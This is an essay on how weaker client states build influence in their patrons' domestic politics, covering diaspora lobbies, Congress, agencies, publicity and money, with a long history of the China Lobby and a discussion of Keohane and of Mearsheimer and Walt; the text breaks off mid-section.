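# How client states lobby and build influence inside their patrons' domestic politics

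## What clients and patrons are, and the ways into a patron's politics

A client state is a weaker state that depends on a stronger one, its patron, for protection, arms or money, but keeps its own government and aims. Egypt, which receives military aid from the United States, is a client of the United States in this sense. E-International Relations' *'Politics of Gratitude'* recounts that scholars who modelled such pairs in the 1980s described the relationship as a solution to insecurity negotiated between unequal states, and argued that sovereign states enter it for the benefits they receive.

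Dependent states can still choose how to deal with their patron. *It's Not the Size, It's the Relationship* (Long 2017) compares three Central American states that were in much the same position relative to Washington in the late 1940s and 1950s. Nicaragua under the Somoza family sought close ties, Guatemala sought autonomy but failed to get it, and Costa Rica gained considerable autonomy while remaining under American protection.

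A client can press its patron from the outside, by bargaining with its government. During the Cold War, when the superpowers competed for allies, one school of thought held that clients could extort economic and military concessions by threatening to change sides. Farley (2010), in *Client States*, associates this argument with Hans Morgenthau, the theorist of power politics, and with the later "offensive realists". Inside leverage is a client's ability to change its patron's policy by working through people and institutions within the patron. James (2022), in *Influencing the United States*, separates the bargaining tactics of junior allies from lobbying (direct, indirect or through a diaspora) and from the building of political and institutional bonds.

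The Cyprus dispute involved both inside leverage and bargaining. *Ethnic Lobbies and US Foreign Policy* (Paul and Paul, 2009) describes how Greek Americans lobbied successfully for an American arms embargo against Turkey after it invaded the island in 1974. This was inside leverage that benefited Greece. Turkey bargained by closing several dozen American bases and listening posts in retaliation, and the United States lifted the embargo in 1978.

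Writers on lobbying often do not separate access from influence. Access means being heard by those who decide. *Access to Politics* quotes the political scientist David Truman, who wrote in 1951 that no interest group can reach power without access to "one or more key points of decision in the government". From 2000 on, Turkey bought high-level access by hiring three former leaders of the House of Representatives, Bob Livingston, Gerald Solomon and Dick Gephardt, to fight bills recognizing the Armenian genocide. Influence is the difference between what the patron did and what it would have done without the client's effort. *Foreign Influence in US Politics* (Grotteria, Miller and Naaraayanan, 2024) cites Ethiopia, whose lobbyists persuaded American lawmakers in 2007 not to cut its aid. This counts as influence if the cut would otherwise have gone through.

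### The five channels

A diaspora lobby consists of citizens of the patron who have family or emotional ties to the client and organize on its behalf. They approach members of Congress and, in election years, presidential candidates, and can offer votes, letters and campaign donations, none of which a foreign government can lawfully offer. Paul and Paul describe how a Greek American organization might work: it sends alerts asking members to write to Congress, and it collects money in a political action committee, a fund that supports candidates, to reward friends and punish enemies. Such groups typically ask for aid and arms for the homeland, or for sanctions on its rival. Greek groups lobbied for years to fix aid to Greece at seven dollars for every ten that went to Turkey. Paul and Paul report an estimate by the political scientist Tony Smith that a group needs a budget of perhaps $1 million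 and 250,000 voters spread over a few congressional districts to begin to have influence.

Diaspora donations can make a distant dispute an issue in a local election. In 1996 Pakistani Americans set out to unseat Larry Pressler, the South Dakota senator behind the law that had halted military aid to Pakistan, and gave at least $150,000 to his opponent, Tim Johnson. Indian Americans gave at least as much to Pressler. But diasporas act independently of the homeland's government, and some oppose it. Most Cuban American groups want Washington to put pressure on the government in Havana, and during the Cold War many East European groups wanted the same for the regimes in their ancestral countries. A client gets help from a diaspora only when they share the same aims.

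Legislators are the next way in, and for most clients the easiest. Congress sets the total for American foreign aid, mostly in one annual spending bill for the State Department and foreign operations, and executive agencies then divide and deliver the money. Representatives of foreign governments therefore concentrate on the committees that control the money or oversee its use. Grotteria and colleagues found that more than a quarter of the meetings with legislators that lobbyists for foreign clients reported between 2000 and 2018 were with members of the Foreign Affairs Committee. A legislator who listens may gain standing with voters who have roots in the client country, or a privately sponsored trip there. The client wants aid, subsidies for its firms, or the defeat of a bill it opposes.

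Government agencies matter because they carry out what Congress pays for. In fiscal year 2019 USAID, then the main American aid agency, handled about 45% of foreign aid, the Defense Department about 30% and the State Department about 15%. A client's officials can deal with their counterparts in these agencies without going through either country's leadership. In *Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations*, Keohane and Nye (1974) use the term transgovernmental relations for direct contact between parts of governments that cabinets and chief executives do not closely guide. Such dealings are easier when officials meet often and when departments quarrel. A client offers an agency help with its job, such as a base, and wants an advocate in the patron's internal debates. Spain had a fairly unified policy in its talks with Washington over bases, while the American government was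 divided. Keohane and Nye call this an asymmetry of coherence. Diaspora groups start with legislators partly because agencies are harder for outsiders to reach than Congress is.

Clients also try to reach the patron's public. They approach editors, broadcasters and lecture audiences, usually through hired publicists, and offer information, films, interviews and a sympathetic story. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for foreign principals to register, defines that work to include attempts to influence "any section of the public". A good reputation helps a client indirectly, by making it easier for politicians to vote its way. A client with a bad reputation may be content if newspapers write about something else. Stephen Walt, a scholar of international relations whom Paul and Paul cite, thinks the United States is especially open to such efforts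 because it has many media outlets, a tradition of free speech and a divided government. He also thinks a foreign state does best when it joins forces with a domestic group that already cares about its cause.

The remaining channel is money paid to parties or politicians. American law forbids foreign governments to contribute to campaigns, so lawful money comes from diaspora donors or from the American lobbyists whom clients hire, who give on their own account. In *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, Liu (2022) found that these lobbyists sought access almost exclusively from legislators they had given money to. Lobbyists who had given were more likely to get access, but only when they shared a party and an outlook with the legislator. Liu does not claim that the contributions caused the access.

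Clients can also gain influence unlawfully, through bribery. Robert Menendez, a Democratic senator from New Jersey who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, received cash, gold bars and luxury cars in a scheme that partly served Egypt. According to the IRS's *Former U.S. Senator Robert Menendez sentenced to 11 years in prison*, he gave Egyptian officials sensitive details about the staff of the American embassy in Cairo in May 2018. Later that month he ghost-wrote a letter for Egypt urging other senators to release a hold on $300 million in aid. Prosecutors also said, according to Fortune (2025), that Menendez worked to protect a monopoly on certifying meat that one of the men paying him had arranged with the Egyptian government. In September 2026, *Ex-NJ Sen. Bob Menendez trying to get his 'gold bars' corruption conviction tossed* (Warren, 2026) reported that his lawyers had asked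 an appeals court for a new trial, arguing that the Constitution's speech or debate clause protected what he did. The letter is good evidence of access, but it is unclear whether it changed any senator's mind.

### Why a divided patron gives a client more to work with

All five channels lead to access points, which are people or bodies within the patron that can start, change or block a policy and that a client can approach. The United States has many by design. Paul and Paul trace them to James Madison, who wanted every interest to have a way in so that none could dominate. They also explain why this favours defenders of existing policy. A new law needs majorities in subcommittee, in committee and on the floor, in both chambers, then agreement on a single text, then the president's approval, while one sympathetic committee chair may be enough to keep an old law in place.

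Hypothetical numbers illustrate the size of this effect. Suppose a client has a 20% chance of winning over each of five access points, and each decides independently. If any one of them can block a change, the client fails to stop it only when all five refuse to help. The chance of that is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the client succeeds about 67% of the time. If the client wants something new that all five must approve, its chance is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, roughly one in three thousand. Where a single person decides everything, both chances are 20%.

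| Patron | Client blocks a change | Client wins something new |
|---|---|---|
| One access point | 20% | 20% |
| Five, always independent | 67% | 0.03% |
| Five, moving together half the time | 44% | 10% |

The weakest assumption is that the five people decide independently. Party discipline, a popular president or a single shocking news story can sway all five at once, and the more they move together, the closer both figures come to 20%. The last row of the table assumes that they decide as one body in half of all cases and separately in the other half. In that row, a client defending what it already has loses a good part of its advantage, while a client with a new request does far better than if they always decided separately.

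The flat 20% is also too simple. A client will go first to its best friends, where the odds are higher, and it may care more than anyone on the other side, since, as Long points out, an issue central to the weaker state can be peripheral to the stronger one. But rivals can use the same access points, so Armenian Americans can block something Turkey wants at any point where Turkey can block a resolution.

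Some vetoes are also weaker than they look, and American arms sales are the clearest case. Before the government formally notifies Congress of a major sale, it informally tells two committees, and by custom it has not gone ahead if the chair or senior minority member of either objects. Each of these four people can therefore place a "hold" on a client's purchase, and a rival state can lobby any of them to do so. But no law requires the government to respect holds, and the Stimson Center describes how the Trump administration pushed past them on sales to Israel and the United Arab Emirates in 2025. The president can also declare an emergency and skip the formal review. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) lists such declarations for sales to Ukraine in 2022 and 2024, to Israel in 2023, 2025 and 2026, and to several Arab states in 2019 and 2026. A hold that the president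 can ignore is much weaker than the one-in-five veto in the model.

What counts as "blocking" also depends on the policy. The American embargo on Cuba stays in force until someone repeals it, so its supporters only have to prevent repeal. Aid runs out each year and needs a fresh vote, so a client that depends on it must keep winning approval, though habit favours renewal. According to a 2010 Cato Institute review of a large study of American domestic lobbying by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, groups defending existing policy usually have an easy time and often need not mobilize at all.

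### Why influence is hard to prove

A patron that does what its client lobbied for might have done it anyway. Paul and Paul argue that the only true test of a lobby's power would be to remove it and see whether legislators behaved differently, which nobody can do. AIPAC, the main pro-Israel lobby in the United States, has a formidable reputation, but scholars still disagree on whether the lobby or Israel's strategic value explains decades of exceptional American support for Israel.

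Explaining NATO's enlargement raises the same problem. In 1997 Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, complained near a microphone he did not know was live that admitting Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic "has nothing to do with world security" and everything to do with ethnic voters in places like Chicago. The director of the Polish American Congress more or less agreed, saying that President Clinton had needed votes. But Boeing and other companies had also lobbied for enlargement, hoping to sell arms, and Clinton's government had its own reasons for wanting it, so no one knows how much of the decision was due to Polish Americans.

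Records of access do not settle such cases. *Does Access Lead to Influence?*, a study of interest groups in the European Union, starts from the premise that access and influence are closely related but empirically distinct, and that the link between them may be spurious. A legislator who already likes a client will meet its lobbyist and vote its way, so the meeting need not have caused the vote. Liu's finding that donations are associated with access only among the like-minded is consistent with this.

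Lobbying can also succeed by keeping an issue from coming up for decision, which the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described in 1962 as a second face of power. Congress has never stopped an arms sale by passing a resolution of disapproval, but its objections have changed the timing and contents of some sales, and the Congressional Research Service thinks they may have dissuaded presidents from proposing others. If a client's friends in Congress kept a sale to its rival from being proposed, the client would gain something valuable that no vote would record.

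There are four competing explanations for why weak clients so often get more than their strength would suggest. The first is that clients steer their patrons because they are more united and determined than the governments they try to influence. The second is that the patron's own interests decide the outcome, so a lobby mostly wins what the patron was already inclined to give. The third is that factions inside the patron use the client's cause against their domestic rivals. The fourth is that the patron's institutions determine how much a client can do, so an effort that works in an open and divided state fails in a closed or united one.

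## The China Lobby from the 1940s to the 1970s

Nationalist China is the best-known case of a client seeking influence inside American politics, and it offers some support for each of the four explanations. "China Lobby" was a hostile nickname, used from the 1940s, for a loose network of Americans and Chinese who backed Chiang Kai-shek. Chiang led the Nationalist Party, which governed China until Mao Zedong's Communists won a civil war in 1949 and drove him to the island of Taiwan, which Americans then called Formosa. Critics who used the nickname usually meant that Chiang was paying his American friends and telling them what to do. Cohen found in *The China Lobby*, a history of the network, that most of these Americans supported Chiang out of conviction and had not been hired.

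### T. V. Soong's wartime network

Chiang's most capable early lobbyist was his brother-in-law T. V. Soong, a Harvard graduate and former finance minister. In the summer of 1940, three years after Japan invaded China, Chiang sent Soong to Washington as his personal representative. The United States was still neutral, and the State Department wanted to keep aid to China small for fear of provoking Japan. Kuo and Lin (2006), in *T. V. Soong in Modern Chinese History*, reconstructed his work there from his private papers, including his telegrams to Chiang. In October 1940 Soong told Chiang that publicity would not be enough and that he had to win over prominent people in every political circle. He proposed to tell them that China accepted Washington's focus on Europe, but that a small part of the aid going to Britain would do several hundred times more good in China.

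Soong's first success came from bargaining. When he learned that the American government planned to buy Chinese tungsten, he asked Chiang to delay the sale so that he could offer the ore as security for a loan. He signed for $25 million that October. For the next loan he worked within the administration, urging the navy secretary, Frank Knox, to submit a proposal for aiding China. The secretary of state also pressed Roosevelt, who accepted Soong's request for a single sum of $100 million. But Soong was taking advantage of a change he had not caused. Japan had just joined Germany and Italy in the Axis and recognized a rival Chinese government, and American officials were coming to expect a war with Japan.

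Soong also learned what a divided government would approve. In late 1940 he and Claire Chennault, an American airman who worked for Chiang, asked for 500 bombers, which the United States would crew and maintain, to attack Japan from Chinese bases. The treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, liked the idea and took it to Roosevelt. The army chief of staff, George Marshall, and the war secretary, Henry Stimson, opposed it because they wanted the aircraft for Britain. Soong then proposed a smaller plan, in which American pilots would resign from the services and sign civilian contracts with a company owned by the Chinese government. Officials quickly agreed, and the pilots formed the American Volunteer Group, better known as the Flying Tigers.

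In early 1941 Soong set up a company, China Defense Supplies, to manage China's military aid under Lend-Lease, the American programme for supplying countries at war with the Axis. Its chairman was Roosevelt's uncle, Frederic Delano. Its other leading members included Thomas Corcoran, a lawyer who had been one of Roosevelt's closest aides, and the journalist Joseph Alsop, whom Soong asked to write to all his influential friends about Chennault's air force. Soong told Chiang that the purpose was to establish "helping hands around President Roosevelt". Some officials wondered whether the company's people were working for Roosevelt or for Soong.

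Roosevelt's own staff invited some of this access. In 1941 Soong presented China's list of needs at a meeting in a general's office. *Memorandum by Mr. Lynn R. Edminster* records that Harry Hopkins, the president's closest adviser, had asked the general to contact the Chinese and find out what they wanted. Soong's task was much easier because the administration was already looking for ways to help China.

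Soong's access to American officials brought limited results. By August 1941 the Americans had approved about $600 million worth of military equipment, but much of it would not be available until 1942. That month Soong wrote to William Donovan, who coordinated American intelligence, that China desperately needed the aircraft it had been promised. The president's son James passed the letter to Hopkins, adding that the promises had turned out to be "just so much bunk". A wartime profile in Time, which strongly supported Chiang, credited Soong with a later loan of $500 million, his biggest. But even this profile described the aid that followed Pearl Harbor as a "dribble", because the Allies put other fronts first.

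Such access also depended on a few individuals. Soong used his standing with Roosevelt to seek the recall of Joseph Stilwell, the American general in China, in a quarrel that drew in rival American commanders. Soong went home in October 1943. When Roosevelt died in April 1945, Soong told a colleague that China would have to start again with a new president.

Kuo and Lin think that Soong's network was very likely the beginning of the China Lobby. The lobby also had an older, mostly American strand. In 1938 Frank and Harry Price, the sons of a missionary in China, founded a committee to stop American firms from selling war supplies to Japan. An American propagandist on the Chinese government's payroll attended the first meeting, and the committee soon took Chinese money. Its leaders later tried to accept contributions only from Americans, and a member who had to register as a foreign agent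 resigned. Cohen thinks the committee may have been responsible for Roosevelt's decision in July 1939 to end the commercial treaty with Japan, which cleared the way for sanctions. The committee's best speaker, the former medical missionary Walter Judd, and another important member, the wealthy Pittsburgh manufacturer Frederick McKee, both campaigned for Chiang after the war.

### Who was paid and who believed

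While the United States and China were fighting Japan together, American friends of China could help Chiang without asking whose interests they served. That became harder after 1943, when American officials began to complain of corruption and repression in his government and of his reluctance to fight the Japanese. By 1946 he was fighting the Communists. President Truman's government had tried and failed to mediate, and Chiang's supporters wanted it to send him every kind of aid except troops.

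Chiang Kai-shek's officials and relatives were the most visible members of the China Lobby. Madame Chiang, an American-educated Christian, had addressed both houses of Congress in 1943 and was popular with the American press. She returned in late 1948 to ask for help in the civil war, but Truman gave her none. The Nationalist embassy also lobbied for aid, as did her brother, T. V. Soong, and her brother-in-law, H. H. Kung, who both acted more or less independently.

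The Chinese embassy's lobbyist, William Goodwin, had moved in American fascist circles in the 1930s. Cohen judges that he was probably better at getting money out of the Chinese government than at influencing politicians. The Justice Department's *Report of the Attorney General to the Congress of the United States* (1952) lists the sums that foreign agents declared. Goodwin appears to have received $25,000 in 1949. The Bank of China paid Allied Syndicates, a New York public-relations firm, $55,000 a year, and the Chinese News Service, the government's publicity office, reported about $63,000 in 1949 and $82,000 in 1951. The three sums for 1949 total less than $150,000. British Information Services, the equivalent office for Britain, reported $970,000 that year, and in 1951 even the delegation of the exiled Basque government declared about three times as much as the Chinese News Service.

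These figures exclude the embassy's own spending, because the Foreign Agents Registration Act exempted accredited diplomats and the Justice Department received no information about what they spent. The embassy handled large sums. Around 1951 the Nationalist government asked two of its air force officers in Washington, Lieutenant General P. T. Mow and his aide, to account for $19 million meant for buying military supplies. According to Time, they publicly refused and accused their superiors of persecuting them, and the government sued. Cohen found evidence that money and officers had gone missing, but no sign that this changed American policy, and as far as he could tell the swindling harmed only the Chinese government.

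Americans who believed in Chiang's cause did more, at their own expense. Alfred Kohlberg, a rich New York importer who had traded with China for years, visited the country in 1943 and came home convinced that the charges of corruption against Chiang were false. He helped found the American China Policy Association, which began as a moderate group and became more extreme as he came to dominate it. McKee ran a more restrained group, the Committee to Defend America by Aiding Anti-Communist China, and recruited a former Democratic national chairman and a prominent labour leader. Henry Luce, who published *Time* and *Life*, had been born in China to missionary parents and gave Chiang admiring coverage for years.

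Judd, by now a Republican congressman from Minnesota, was the cause's best-informed advocate in the House. Its leaders in the Senate were the Republicans William Knowland of California, known as "the senator from Formosa", and Styles Bridges of New Hampshire, and Pat McCarran of Nevada, a very conservative Democrat. Cohen found no evidence that the Chinese government, Kohlberg or McKee had bought any member of Congress. Most members who voted for aid cared little for Chiang himself and saw helping him as part of a worldwide struggle against communism.

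Nationalist officials still supplied their American supporters with an explanation for the attacks on Chiang. Hu Shih, a philosopher and former ambassador in Washington, maintained that Communist agents were behind them. He said that American scholars at the Institute of Pacific Relations, the main centre of Asian studies in the United States, relied on Chinese researchers who were secretly Communists. Kohlberg took up the idea and campaigned from 1944 to expose the institute, though at first nobody listened.

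### Aid, the White Paper and "who lost China"

In February 1948 Truman asked Congress for $570 million in economic aid to China. Congress passed the China Aid Act in April as part of the law that launched the Marshall Plan. The act authorized $463 million, less than he had requested, but set aside $125 million of that for Chiang to spend as he liked, which in practice meant on arms. Congress later provided $400 million in all.

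Cohen saw this as Congress forcing a reluctant administration to continue aid. Truman had won money to protect Greece and Turkey by warning of a worldwide Communist threat, which made it hard for him to explain why China should not get some too. Later archival research has disputed that his administration needed forcing. The aid did not save Chiang, whose armies collapsed over the following winter.

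Chiang's friends had less success in 1949. McCarran's bill to lend China $1.5 billion never passed. In October, after the Communists had proclaimed the People's Republic, Congress voted $75 million for Truman to spend at his discretion in the "general area of China".

In August 1949 the State Department tried to end the argument over Chiang's defeat by publishing the China White Paper, more than a thousand pages of documents and commentary. It was meant to show that Chiang had lost because of his own government's failings and that no reasonable American effort could have saved him. Senators Bridges, Knowland, McCarran and one other called it a whitewash, and Judd accused the department of leaving out documents that hurt its case. The publication also gave critics many old dispatches to search for evidence of bias against Chiang.

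Chiang's American supporters blamed his defeat on disloyal officials who, they said, had lost China by withholding the aid that would have saved him. In early 1950 Kohlberg and the newspaper columnist George Sokolsky found an ally in Joseph McCarthy, the Wisconsin senator who was accusing the State Department of harbouring Communists. The campaign did not stop Truman from announcing in January 1950 that he would send no military help to Taiwan. His officials kept preparing to recognize the Communist government and to let it take China's seat at the United Nations.

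The Korean War reversed these policies. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and within two days Truman sent the navy to protect Taiwan. By the end of the year American and Chinese troops were fighting each other in Korea. The lobby's people, money and arguments had hardly changed since the spring, which is good evidence that they were not enough by themselves to change policy. Cohen concludes that the war accomplished what Kohlberg and the embassy could not, and that without it the United States and China might well have come to terms early.

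The lobby could still have mattered by delaying American recognition of the Communist government. Britain recognized it in January 1950, and if Washington had done the same, the United States and China would have had diplomatic relations when they fought in Korea. But the Communists also contributed to the delay by seizing American consular property in Beijing that same month, which would have made recognition awkward for any president.

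The lobby's effect on individuals is easier to see. In 1951 and 1952 McCarran chaired hearings on the Institute of Pacific Relations that drew on Kohlberg's charges. A few of those charges were sound. Roberts (2021), in *Article Review 1037*, notes that two of the institute's Chinese researchers were secret members of the Chinese Communist Party, as Hu Shih had suspected, and that Frederick Field, a leading officer in the 1930s, was a secret member of the American Communist Party. The Justice Department's list of foreign agents includes Field as a representative of the Bank of China in Communist Beijing. But McCarran and McCarthy went on to pursue diplomats and scholars simply for doubting Chiang.

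John Service, a diplomat who had reported from wartime China, lost his job in December 1951, according to papers in the Truman Library. Other China specialists were driven out of the State Department or moved to work on Europe. Most of the academics kept their jobs, but several had to prove their political soundness to get a passport, and the government did not consult the Harvard historian John Fairbank again until the late 1960s. A president who wanted a different China policy in the 1950s would have found few people in his government willing to argue for one. The Korean War and McCarthy had a great deal to do with this, so it is hard to attribute to the client alone, but Kohlberg had named many of the targets before the war began or McCarthy took up the issue.

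### Truman's investigation

Truman decided to fight back against the China Lobby in June 1951, after it came up in Senate hearings on his dismissal of General Douglas MacArthur, who had wanted to widen the war in Korea. On 11 June he wrote to the attorney general, ordering him to find "all its ramifications" and to take "whatever action the facts require". He also named the real estate lobby as another that needed investigating. Swann Galleries' auction catalogue prints the letter under the title *Investigates Charges of Communists in China Lobby*, which is wrong because the lobby's members were the ones accusing others of communism.

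His own agencies were reluctant. On the day of the letter, the CIA's legislative counsel, Pforzheimer (1951), wrote a memorandum for the director titled *The China Lobby*. He reported that Secretary of State Dean Acheson had promised senators the executive branch's full cooperation, but advised that this was a controversy "we should try to avoid if possible".

Congress was no keener to investigate. Brien McMahon, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, and Wayne Morse, a Republican from Oregon who often opposed his party, asked the Foreign Relations Committee to spend $50,000 on an inquiry into Nationalist influence since Pearl Harbor. Time, whose publisher was not a neutral observer, mocked McMahon for waving at "an old dragon". The inquiry never got going. Most members sympathized with Chiang's cause, and McCarran chaired the Judiciary Committee. In terms of the previous section's model,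 the lobby's friends held the access points where an investigation could have started.

*Something uniquely sinister in U.S. history* (2024), a study in *Presidential Studies Quarterly*, uses archival evidence to describe the Truman White House's investigation of the China Lobby. Truman's advisers suspected that illicit money from Chiang's government, illegal lobbying by unregistered agents and the propaganda of activists close to McCarthy were connected. They feared that charges of treason were preventing Americans from discussing foreign policy sensibly. No congressional committee was willing to manage an inquiry, so the White House ran its own. It found "tantalizing clues but no prosecutable conclusions", and mainly raised doubts about Truman's judgement.

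The claim that Chiang's money was behind McCarthy remains a suspicion. Truman had strong reasons to look for proof and the whole executive branch to help him, but he found none. The investigation could easily have missed evidence, because diplomats did not have to report their spending and the agencies involved did not want to investigate.

Journalists made bolder claims. In March 1952 an assistant to the CIA's director read a draft exposé that *The Reporter*, a liberal magazine, was about to publish. His summary, the CIA's *Magazine Piece* (1952), lists allegations that the Nationalist government had put more than $2 million into the 1948 Republican campaign and that the Chinese ambassador was a principal bagman. He recommended that no senior CIA official have any visible connection with the exposé. Cohen, who read the published articles, thought they implied more than the magazine could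 prove.

That April, Morse presented the Senate with documents describing Nationalist plans to influence American policy. Some mentioned cooperation with Goodwin, Judd and Knowland. The embassy admitted that the documents were cables from its offices but denied that the official Morse named had sent them. Cohen thinks the cables mainly show that the embassy deceived its own government about its successes, while its hired agents deceived the embassy. Lobbyists whose pay depends on results have reason to exaggerate them, so a client's own files can make its lobbying look more powerful than it was.

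### The Committee of One Million

After the Korean armistice in 1953, word spread that the United Nations would soon seat the People's Republic of China. A group of conservatives started a petition against it under the name of the Committee of One Million Against the Admission of Communist China to the United Nations. Its organizer, Marvin Liebman, was a publicist and former Communist. The committee disbanded in 1954 after collecting its million signatures, and Liebman revived it as a permanent body the next year.

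The committee drew support from liberals as well as conservatives. The liberal Democrats Paul Douglas and Hubert Humphrey both lent their names, and Douglas headed the signatures on one of its warnings against closer relations with Beijing, quoted in Time's *The Campaign for Realism Cuts Both Ways*. Ahead of an election, probably that of 1956, the committee asked both parties to put its position in their platforms, according to Time. Anticommunism explains this broad support better than fondness for Chiang does. A senator could sign without political risk, whereas refusing might lead to questions about who had lost China.

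The fullest study of the committee is by the historian Jeffrey Crean, who used Liebman's papers. Tudda (2020) summarizes the study's findings in *Article Review 1002*. The committee was strongest in the mid-1950s, when it could point to favourable opinion polls and the memory of McCarthyism to frighten politicians who thought of improving relations with Beijing. But Liebman never raised much money, and he was lobbying Congress, while the General Assembly decided who sat in the United Nations.

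Congress still had some influence, because keeping Beijing out of the United Nations depended on American diplomats persuading other governments every year. In 1954 Knowland, then the Senate majority leader, said he would resign the post and campaign for the United States to leave the UN if it admitted Communist China. No president could ignore such a threat from Congress, but Congress could not make other countries keep voting with Washington.

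Presidents treated the lobby as dangerous. John F. Kennedy secretly promised Chiang that the United States would veto any attempt to seat Beijing at the United Nations, and Lyndon Johnson feared the committee's power. In 1960 a publisher printed *The China Lobby in American Politics*, by the young professor Ross Koen, but did not distribute it after the Nationalist Chinese embassy reportedly threatened to sue. Chiang's government was also still paying public-relations professionals. The Spectator's *The Pricelessness of Publicity* describes Senator William Fulbright's investigation of Hamilton Wright, a firm that in 1960 was working for Nationalist China, South Africa and Mexican tourism at the same time.

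Fear of the lobby was only one reason Kennedy and Johnson were cautious toward Beijing. Kennedy was putting off many risky decisions, and Johnson was preoccupied with Vietnam. Beijing might have rebuffed them anyway, since China was going through a famine in the early 1960s and then the Cultural Revolution, Mao's violent campaign against supposed enemies within. After America's allies relaxed their restrictions on trade with China in 1957, American businessmen asked Washington to reconsider its embargo. The historian Huang attributes their failure partly to opposition from officials and the China Lobby, and partly to the small Chinese market, which gave business little reason to keep trying.

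By the mid-1960s the committee was losing influence. Fulbright held hearings in 1966 at which scholars, including Fairbank, called for engagement with China, and liberal Republicans began to change sides. In the General Assembly, support for seating Beijing grew to a tie in 1965 and a simple majority in 1970. Taiwan kept its seat only because the United States had persuaded the Assembly to treat the matter as an "important question", which required a two-thirds majority.

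Liebman expected Richard Nixon, who became president in 1969, to rescue the cause. Nixon had built his career on pursuing Communists and had long been close to Chiang's supporters. Yet in 1967 he had written in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States must "come to grips with the reality of China". A conservative activist who completely misunderstood the article sent it to Liebman, who wrote confidently that Nixon was on their side. In *A Lobby in Winter* (2016), Crean argues that Nixon deliberately misled them, reassuring the right while courting intellectuals and senators who wanted a new policy.

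In July 1971 Nixon announced that his adviser Henry Kissinger had secretly visited Beijing and that he would go there himself. Nixon reached out to conservatives who might have led a revolt, including Ronald Reagan and the writer William F. Buckley, but ignored Judd. Judd had revived the committee's finances after its members pushed Liebman out, and he now paid for a massive last campaign to win back politicians and the public, but it failed. On 25 October the UN General Assembly rejected the two-thirds requirement by 59 votes to 55, then voted 76 to 35 to seat the People's Republic and expel Chiang's representatives. Nixon went to Beijing the following February, with hardly a protest in Washington.

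The defeat shows how little the committee could do against a determined president, but Nixon was unusually hard to attack. Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said at the time that only a Republican, perhaps only a Nixon, could have got away with it. Since 1955, China and the Soviet Union had quarrelled, the war in Vietnam had weakened the case for fighting communism everywhere, and many conservatives had come to care more about keeping Taiwan independent than about isolating Beijing. Tudda admits that he left the committee out of his book on Nixon and China because he was writing about policymakers pursuing the national interest as they saw it and did not think to examine interest groups. Part of the disagreement over the lobby's power comes from the historians' sources, since Soong's admirers have worked from Soong's papers and Crean from Liebman's.

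### What the lobby wanted and what it got

| What the lobby wanted | What happened | What is in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and arms against Japan | Roosevelt lent hundreds of millions of dollars; arms arrived slowly | How much was due to Soong and how much to the approach of war with Japan |
| Aid in the civil war | Congress passed the China Aid Act in 1948; Chiang still lost | Whether Congress forced Truman's hand |
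| A large rescue loan in 1949 | McCarran's $1.5 billion bill failed | Little |
| American protection for Taiwan | Truman refused help in January 1950 and sent the navy in June | Little; the Korean War changed his mind |
| No recognition of Beijing | Washington withheld it until 1979, when Congress also passed the Taiwan Relations Act | Whether Truman would have recognized Beijing in 1950 if the lobby had not existed |
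| The removal of Chiang's critics from government | Service and other China specialists lost their posts | How much was due to Kohlberg and how much to McCarthy and the Korean War |
| Beijing kept out of the United Nations | Washington succeeded until October 1971 | Whether presidents feared the lobby or wanted the same thing |
| A continued trade embargo | It lasted until Nixon relaxed it in 1971 | Whether business would have pushed harder if the market had been larger |

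## The view that clients steer their patrons

In "The Big Influence of Small Allies," published in *Foreign Policy* in 1971, the political scientist Robert Keohane described three ways that countries with little money and few soldiers influenced the decisions of the United States. They bargained formally with the American government. They built close ties with one part of it, such as the armed services or the CIA, whose officials then argued for them in Washington. They also courted American interest groups and public opinion. The last two methods depend on divisions within the patron, whereas in formal bargaining the ally deals with the patron as a single party.

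Three years later Keohane and Nye, writing on the asymmetry of coherence, listed Spain, Nationalist China, Israel and Canada among the countries that had used the size and diversity of the American government to make up for America's greater power. This could happen when one department needs the client's cooperation and wants an agreement soon, while the cost falls on Congress or on another department's budget. The first department would have good reason to urge concessions, and it might let its foreign counterparts know how far its own government will go. The client could then wait, because it would mostly be dealing with the part of the patron that wants an agreement.

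The Spanish case concerned one naval base and three airbases, which the United States had used since 1953 under an agreement with the dictator Francisco Franco. The agreement came up for renewal in September 1968. Spain's supporters in Washington were mainly in the armed forces, which wanted to stay in Spain. That November General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, assured Spanish officers that American troops on their soil protected Spain better than a written promise would. Time's *Talk Around the Bases* reported in 1969 that Spain wanted $700 million in military aid and that bargaining had broken down. The airbases were no longer essential by then, but the naval base at Rota still served submarines carrying Polaris nuclear missiles. Spain's foreign minister, Fernando María Castiella, flew to Washington, met President Nixon and settled for an agreement in principle that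 kept the lease open while the talks continued.

Spain got a new agreement in August 1970, but with far less aid than it had asked for and no defence treaty, even though its government had been more coherent than the American one throughout. Senators had learned of Wheeler's assurance and objected that the generals were committing the United States to defend a dictatorship. The armed forces advocated strongly for Spain, but the Senate limited what they could promise.

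Keohane wrote from the American point of view. James reviews the same tactics from the junior ally's, and asks in his title whether "the game [is] worth the candle" for it. Each tactic has drawbacks. Threatening to leave the alliance uses up goodwill, and the threat loses its force if the ally never carries it out. Lobbying costs money and exposes the client to accusations of meddling, as Egypt's dealings with Senator Menendez did. Ties to particular officials last only while those officials hold office, as T. V. Soong found when Roosevelt died.

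Shapiro (2024), in *America's Ally Problem*, takes up a version of Keohane's puzzle, asking why seemingly vulnerable allies ignore American demands. He attributes this to effective lobbying, Washington's desire to lead, and its concern for its credibility. A patron that fears looking unreliable will hesitate to punish an ally that defies it. The desire to lead and the concern for credibility are Washington's own, so on this account clients are partly exploiting attitudes they did not create.

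### The Israel lobby argument

The most disputed version of the view concerns Israel. Mearsheimer and Walt (2006), in *The Israel Lobby and U.S. Foreign Policy*, argued that the Israel lobby had diverted American policy in the Middle East further from the national interest than any other lobby had. They first made the case in the *London Review of Books* that March and expanded it into a book in 2007. According to Massing (2006), in *The Storm over the Israel Lobby*, no academic essay had provoked so strong a reaction since Samuel Huntington's "The Clash of Civilizations?" in 1993.

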